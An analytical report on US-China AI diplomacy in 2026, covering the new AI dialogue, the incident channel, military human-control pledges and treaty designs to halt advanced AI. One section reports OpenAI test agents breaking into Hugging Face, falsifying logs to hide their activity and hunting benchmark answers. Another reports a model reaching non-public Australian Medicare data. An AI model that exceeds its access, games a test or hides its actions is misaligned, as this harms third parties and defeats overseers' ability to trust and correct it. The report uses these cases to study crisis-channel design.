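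The first official accounts of the Beijing summit left AI out. AI does not appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) or in the main points of Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing, both of which Harding (2026) lists in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* also found no explicit mention of technology issues in either government's readout.

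The agreement to talk became official on 19 May, four days after the summit, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials had described the same conversations more ambitiously. Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and Bessent had announced his protocol on non-state actors. In September the two governments announced a dialogue, but the Chinese list of outcomes contained no protocol.

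### Washington, September 2026

By then, the two countries' trade negotiators had taken over the coordination of AI issues, according to Reuters reports cited by Fudan University. Trade teams meet often and already have a working relationship, but they don't command armed forces or run nuclear systems. Their involvement also brings AI safety closer to the dispute over chips. Bessent, whose main job is economic policy, worked on the incident channel at a meeting with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges between the trade teams as candid and constructive. These exchanges probably explain why both governments referred to the "next" exchange of a dialogue they were only then establishing.

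Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. The Chinese text is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares it with the American text as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

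| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
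| Terminology | Both sides agree to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two sides' commitments match closely, and differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This difference may matter little in practice, since the American government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The lack of definitions is more serious. Triolo had expected the negotiators to work on defining basic terms, but Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

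Wang Yi described a slightly broader agreement than the Chinese list, which commits the two sides only to exchanging views. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says the presidents also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This is close to what Bessent wanted in May, so cooperation against criminals and terrorists may be the easiest next step.

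The Chinese list also includes, outside its eight numbered items, a statement that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum has no stated connection with AI, but if completed, it could be more useful in a confrontation than a channel run by economic officials.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own position and reports no reply from Trump. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship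 as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. The readout does not mention military AI.

The account of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times. In the same answer he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later repeated this narrower version. The broader version would require a human to take part even when an air defense system chooses which incoming drone to shoot down, while the narrower one could allow such systems to remain fully automatic.

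Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no one had announced what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The public evidence for a mutual pledge is therefore Bessent's statement. Xi's words about human control are compatible with it, and the Chinese government may have chosen not to publish what he said in private. But if Chinese forces later automated a major operation, US officials would have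 no Chinese text to cite.

Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It may also require less human control, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

### Did the new dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was operational.

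It remains unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor the press accounts of what Trump and Bessent said afterwards mention a session of the dialogue or name any delegates. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation, or a meeting between their advisers, as the promised exchange, but neither appears to have said so publicly. The readout and press accounts also name no office that would answer a call, so the channel too should count as agreed but not yet shown to exist. KJZZ concluded that Trump's Asian trip had mostly produced agreements to continue discussions, including a promise of further talks on nuclear risks from his joint meeting with Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin.

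### What the American government wants

Trump wants to keep the American lead in AI and avoid rules that might slow development. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi asked him during the same visit for closer coordination on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

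He has nevertheless become more willing to talk about danger. In September, CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Two months later he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super". KJZZ points out that he was under pressure at home from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Joint guardrails also conflict less with his rejection of global regulation than they may seem to, because an arrangement between two presidents gives no international body authority over American companies, and either president can abandon it.

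In May, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested for the same reason. He wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". In November, he said that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. On this view, the United States can exchange testing methods and warnings with China, but has no reason to offer to slow development.

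### What the Chinese government wants

Human control has been Xi's most consistent theme. In Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he also tells Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", a mild objection to export controls. Global Times reported that the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected openly to the November rule on remote access to chips.

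Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. This conflicts with Bessent's attempt to keep safety separate from competition. If China insists on linking chips to safety, the United States may have to relax its chip controls to obtain detailed safety commitments, which would reduce the American lead that Bessent thinks makes the talks possible. If the United States refuses, China can still endorse general principles without making concessions.

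The September text could also cause trouble. The Chinese list added "respect" to the May formula of fairness and reciprocity, and Wang Yi said this included respect for each side's core interests and major concerns. Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, had already warned that China might portray American arms sales to Taiwan as a breach of the political consensus. The AI dialogue is part of the same package, so a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt it.

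China also has reasons to avoid strict rules. Lee argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing regards AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. She expects it to write rules while speeding up deployment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A rule that made commanders wait for human judgement would reduce that benefit, though American commanders have the same incentive to decide quickly.

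Each side has also attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent credited the American lead, while Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. According to Asia Times (2026), they cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. Such claims help each government defend the talks at home, but they make concessions harder to justify if the public believes them.

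### How far could the talks go?

Most analysts expect narrow agreements. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. But he considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Harding also thinks grand bargains are probably out of reach, because the two countries remain strategic competitors and future meetings will mainly manage tensions.

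Some Chinese scholars have reached a similar conclusion from a more cooperative starting point. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on possible AI accidents, discussion of shared terms, and communication about incidents. The September agreement includes communication about incidents, and Bessent has promised something close to the technical exchanges. There has been little visible progress on shared terms, and neither government has announced joint exercises.

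Triolo would go further on defense. He suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" so that China could use advanced AI to protect critical infrastructure. This would address the fears that Mythos raised in China. But the same tools could also be used for attacks, so the proposal conflicts with the American policy of keeping the lead.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI accidents and crises, which could help crisis stability, but they have done almost nothing about the AI race. Trump returned from Shenzhen saying, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, comes closest to describing the situation in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), where he says the United States appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological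 advantage.

### What is binding, declared and undefined

None of these commitments appears to be legally binding. The September commitments appear in two separate announcements, neither of which sets out penalties or inspections. The planned military memorandum would be more formal, but its announcement does not mention AI. The Geneva dialogue ended after one meeting, which shows how easily a new administration can let such an arrangement lapse.

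The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the military pledge of November 2026 are both declarations of principle. The pledge is weaker because only the American side has described it publicly. The promises to set up the dialogue and the incident channel are easier to test. For example, a published date and list of participants would show that the dialogue had met.

The governments have not publicly defined an "incident", a "major" military action or human "involvement". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same Straits Times preview as Chan, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line. Trump and Xi may be able to settle some of these questions at their next meeting, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects at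 the G20 summit in Miami in December.

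## What would rules for incidents and military use have to contain?

Rules for incidents would have to specify what each government reports to the other, how quickly, through whom and with what evidence. Rules for military AI would have to specify what a human must do before a weapon fires or an operation begins. The American and Chinese promises of September and November 2026 leave nearly all of this undecided.

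### The steps of an incident channel

First, a company has to notice that its model has done something dangerous and tell its own government. That government then decides whether to warn the other government. If it does, the other government checks the warning and chooses a response.

Bessent described the planned channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the victim of a runaway program may notice it before the developer does. A country under attack therefore also needs to be able to use the channel to describe what it sees and ask whether the attacker comes from the other country. Whoever receives the question needs the legal power to make domestic developers search their records within hours.

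Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without that requirement, a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has good reason to delay reporting. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons for doubt.

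The governments must also agree on which incidents require a warning to the other side. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch incidents early but could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them. Chan's would produce few warnings, and some would come too late.

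A warning threshold based on probability would be hard to apply because, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution notes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. It would be simpler to base the threshold on the target. Any intrusion into nuclear systems or critical infrastructure could require an immediate warning, even if it caused no damage, and officials could review lesser incidents at regular meetings.

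Each government needs someone ready to answer when the other calls about an incident. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions, and Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that the United States divides the subject among several agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that both countries lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements.

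A government's first message about an incident need not explain everything. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests that it could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The government must also prove that the message is genuine, because AI can imitate an official's voice or writing. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, proposes that the two sides agree on protocols for verifying text and voice, and promise not to use AI to fake communications.

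A message that really comes from the rival government may still be false. Suppose the government under attack thinks there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. If its rival would report 90 per cent of real accidents, and would claim an accident after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, a report of an accident lowers the probability of a deliberate attack from 50 to 25 per cent. Without a report, the probability rises to about 88 per cent. The more reliably governments use the channel to report real accidents, the more suspicious silence becomes, even when the developer does not know what has happened. A prompt message saying that the incident is still under investigation would reduce this danger.

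The last step is responding to the warning. Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to do this, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They could agree, for example, that the sender will stop the program and that the receiver will not retaliate for a fixed number of hours unless the attack continues.

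### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

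Suppose the agents had instead entered the network of a Chinese power company, and the investigation had then taken the same course.

| Date in 2026 | What happened in the real case | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents break in | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected | That it knew of no such operation and would ask its companies |
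| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own | Which company was responsible, and what the test was for |
| 27–30 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline and then corrects it | When the agents acted and what they reached |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | How the agents coordinated the attack |

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, but OpenAI took about nine days to recognise the attack as its own. If asked before then, the US government would have honestly answered that it knew nothing, which is also what a government that had ordered the attack would have said.

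Even after 20 July, innocence would have been hard to prove. Hugging Face's datasets were a plausible place to look for test answers, which made the agents' purpose fairly clear. A power company's control system would be an implausible place to look for them. The best evidence of purpose would be OpenAI's own records, and Beijing would have to trust an American company not to have altered them. OpenAI did ask the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

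The public account also changed as the investigation continued. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face corrected its statements about how long the attack lasted and, on 30 July, about which outside parties were involved. An unknown third party had set up some of the test software that the agents encountered. In a confrontation, Chinese officials might suspect that this party was an American intelligence agency. The two governments would therefore need to agree that early messages are provisional and that a correction is not an admission of lying.

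Secrets in each side's logs limit what it can share. Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline from about 17,600 logged events, but kept the logs on its own systems because they included stolen credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A Chinese power company would be at least as reluctant to send its logs to Washington. But investigators could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or password. Matching hashes would show that both sides held the same stolen password without revealing it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection when it asked the company to cancel credentials OpenAI had found and learned that the company had already cancelled them.

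A match would identify the source of the attack but would not rule out that an official had ordered it. Practical help would be more persuasive. If Washington immediately gave Beijing the stolen passwords and described the software flaws the agents had used, Chinese engineers could shut the agents out. A government that had planned the attack would be giving up the access it wanted. American intelligence agencies might object, because the same flaws could be useful to them elsewhere.

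In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have to consider that possibility if an American model entered its systems.

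### What made earlier lines work

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope the messenger would not stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It gave them a fast, private connection, but they still had to decide when to use it.

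In the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create such a risk. An AI agreement could copy these duties almost directly, since an unexplained intrusion into a warning system is among the most dangerous incidents that an AI agent could cause.

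The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more frequent but less serious dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, to signal their intentions, and to meet every year to review incidents. These meetings let officers deal with complaints among themselves before politicians turned them into disputes about national honour.

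US-Chinese hotlines have a worse record. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days or longer. Better equipment would not solve this, but the two leaders could authorise technical staff in advance to acknowledge a message, compare hashes and confirm that a system is still under attack, since none of these steps would require a political judgement about blame.

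Some US-Chinese arrangements have lasted, including the maritime military agreement that Godek and Elmgren cite in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. They propose a similar standing dialogue on AI, in which officials would define incidents, share routine information, agree on how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would also take part. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat warns that unrelated issues derailed some past efforts, while others turned into exchanges of grievances. This is a reason to keep the AI dialogue separate from disputes over chips and Taiwan.

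### What counts as human control?

The easiest military rule to accept is that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observes that both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. An analysis from CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, therefore recommends that working-level experts hold talks on AI in nuclear operations. These could cover, for example, whether an AI system's warning of an attack needs confirmation from sensors that do not rely on the same software.

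A rule for conventional operations would be much harder to write. The Straits Times reported one version of the November pledge, in which Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, this requires one person to approve the start of a campaign and allows machines to choose every target afterwards.

Human involvement in a single decision can also mean very different things. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system reported five American missile launches. He had only minutes to decide. He doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a false alarm.

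In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. An intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, a human took part in every decision but exercised very little judgement.

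A useful definition of human control would have to require the conditions Petrov had: another source of information, enough knowledge to doubt the machine, and the freedom to disagree with it. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on military AI, writes in his response to Sisson that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

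Such a definition would limit the speed of war. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes can approve six. A commander who wanted to keep the faster pace would need 30 times as many officers.

### Current practice on both sides

On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi's Washington visit ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Led by a four-star officer, it is to supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth said the pace of war was "changing faster than the process to support it". The command will be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each armed service will set up its own component,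 according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while ensuring that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability stay clear (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). Fudan University notes that the memorandum places responsibility for the use of AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. Assigning responsibility helps investigators identify who is to blame after a mistake, but it does not by itself give the responsible person more time to prevent one.

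China also wants to decide faster, while its diplomats call for human control. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He said AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The Arms Control Association says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to process more information faster, to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage".

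### Leaving nuclear command and control alone

Several experts propose limits on interfering with the other country's nuclear command and control. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on these systems. Jiang would forbid AI to attack them autonomously. Kahl suggests a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with them at all. Under Sisson's and Jiang's versions, a human could still order such an attack, and even Kahl's would permit one that used no AI.

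A complete ban on interference would do more for crisis stability, because a government that loses contact with its nuclear forces will fear a first strike whether a human or a machine caused the failure. It would also require more restraint. The United States would have to give up a possible way to limit damage in a nuclear war, and both countries might even have to restrict spying on these networks, because it can look like the start of an attack.

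The governments would also have to agree on which systems the rule protects. Sun points out that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and that separating the two roles is often technically infeasible. A full list of protected systems would show the rival what to attack if the agreement failed. A rule that covered every satellite with both roles would put much of the enemy's conventional communications off limits in a war. A short list of obvious systems, such as early-warning satellites and the leaders' emergency communications, may be the most either side would accept.

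One advantage of this rule over a rule on human control is that breaches are easier to detect. A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear network has some evidence of a breach, even if it cannot immediately tell who is responsible. It has no comparable way to discover that a foreign officer is approving targets without reading them.

### Exchanges on testing

Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and describe their procedures without sharing code. They would also notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms and discuss the safety lessons afterwards. Bessent has said he expects exchanges on testing civilian models, but military tests are more sensitive because they reveal where a weapon fails.

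Each military could test human control without revealing much about the weapon itself by secretly inserting false recommendations into its own training exercises and counting how many its officers rejected. If they approved nearly all of them, the officers would not be exercising real control. The two sides could compare methods without publishing their results, and each would learn something useful about its own forces. Sun's proposal to log cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from expected outcomes would serve a similar purpose.

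### Are unverifiable pledges empty?

Inspectors could not easily check most of these promises. Kahl explains that it is extremely difficult to tell by observation whether a drone has AI software, and that the openness needed for checking could expose military secrets. A state could sign a pledge, automate its forces and deny having done so. Sceptics also worry about what declarations could lead to. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and talks on military AI but opposes enforceable limits on American developers. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

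Defenders of pledges can reply that armed forces work from written orders. If a government tells its forces that a human must authorise each strike, they write doctrine around that step, train officers for it and buy the communications links needed to authorise strikes by distant weapons. Removing the step later would take time, and many people would know about it. A pledge can also change how a rival interprets an accident. A captain who believes that Chinese drones need human permission to fire is more likely to treat one drone's unexpected manoeuvre as a malfunction, although the same belief would make an actual shot look deliberate.

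The Biological Weapons Convention is a serious counterexample, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders saw an advantage in cheating and could hide it. A leader gains much less by secretly letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because the machine could act against orders or make a mistake. The nuclear pledge is therefore likely to hold fairly well without inspection. The pledge on major operations is weaker because faster targeting could win battles. Its effect will depend largely on whether the two governments turn it into orders, training and contracts for their own forces.

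## What would an agreement to limit or share advanced AI look like?

An agreement on advanced AI could stop both countries from building more capable systems, restrict such systems only after tests reveal a danger, slow development, or give both countries the same systems. Each design is meant to remove the fear that a rival will suddenly become too strong to resist, a fear that pledges about incidents and military use leave in place.

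### A halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They want development to stop until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

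The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the proposed limit.

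To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

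Limits on compute would lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After five years, it would match a run 243 times larger (3^5) using the original methods. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small sites. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

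An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under Fearon's model of preventive war, a halt would keep the weaker state's prospects from getting worse. China would have little reason to attack American data centres that could not produce a superintelligence, and the United States would have little reason to rush. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The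 treaty is therefore meant to be worldwide, and would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out.

### Enforcing a halt

The consensus rule is a serious weakness. Inspectors could search a suspected secret site only if the whole council agreed, so the United States and China could each block a search of their own territory or a finding that they had violated the treaty. Each country would still have its intelligence agencies and its inspectors at the other's declared facilities. But if they found signs of a secret project and the other country refused a search, the treaty would offer no peaceful way to settle the matter.

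The agreement would, however, let a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "protective actions", including cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and the other members would promise not to treat them as aggression. This is similar to MAIM, except that the parties would agree in advance on what justifies an attack. The threat of attack might deter a weaker country, but between the United States and China it would carry a risk of nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate for a strike on one's own territory is hard to believe.

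Enforcement would also have to prevent breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government leaving to race would be unlikely to comply. With 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the legal limit on a training run in under three hours and complete a run a thousand times that limit in about four months. Nobody knows how large a training run superintelligence would require, so other countries could not tell how long they had to respond.

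Destroying existing chips and dismantling the industry that makes them might extend this time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would stop people from using today's AI. They also mention building switches into the clusters that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. This arrangement would be stable only if a country whose own chips had stopped working could still disable its rival's. Otherwise, each side would have an incentive to use its switch first.

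Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and they describe how cooperation could grow in stages:

1. The two leaders issue a declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.
2. The governments open secure lines between senior AI and cyber officials, exchange confidential lists of important systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
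3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Countries build it under continued supervision.

The planned US-Chinese incident channel would belong to the second stage. The two governments have not announced the first-stage promise on cyberattacks.

### A conditional treaty

A government that doubts superintelligence is near has little reason to stop developing advanced AI now, but it might agree to stop if the danger became clear. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty on this basis in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Supervision would begin immediately, and a pause would follow only if a model proved too dangerous.

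The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would apply to models above a compute threshold chosen by national AI safety institutes. Earlier proposals they reviewed put the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to some of its internal workings. They could also require a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that the risk stays below a set level. Nuclear regulators already use such levels. The American regulator, for example, aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

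If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the country responsible would have to pause the model's development. That decision would depend on the institutes' judgement, since the proposal contains no fixed list of danger signs. Ideally, the treaty would also apply to military models.

According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive could still support a treaty of this design, because it would restrict development only when a model came close to causing a global threat. Some technology executives expect human-level AI within two or three years, while sceptics think it could take another decade. The article adds that supervising compute on equal terms could replace the controls that Washington imposes on its own.

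The treaty would only partly remove the motive to race. Before a pause, both countries could build as fast as they liked, and each would want to be ahead when the pause came. The pause would also apply only to the model that had failed its tests, so a country with weaker models could keep training until they reached the same level. This would reassure the trailing country but give the leader a strong reason to dispute the test results.

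The tests are not yet reliable enough to settle such a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's own institute has said the tests cannot certify a system as safe. Suppose the institutes have a 90 per cent chance of recognising each dangerous model, independently of the others. Their chance of catching all of ten such models is then only about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon.

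Security rules may also allow only American testers to examine the most sensitive parts of American models, and only Chinese testers to examine those of Chinese models. Each government would then have to accept the other's assessment of the other country's developers. The international network of safety institutes did not include China when the South China Morning Post published its article in 2025.

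A conditional treaty might also take effect too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that stopping is much easier before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use that model as well as how they train new ones. Scholefield and colleagues warn that governments may respond only to actual harm. Events in 2026 partly support this warning. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

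### Pacing

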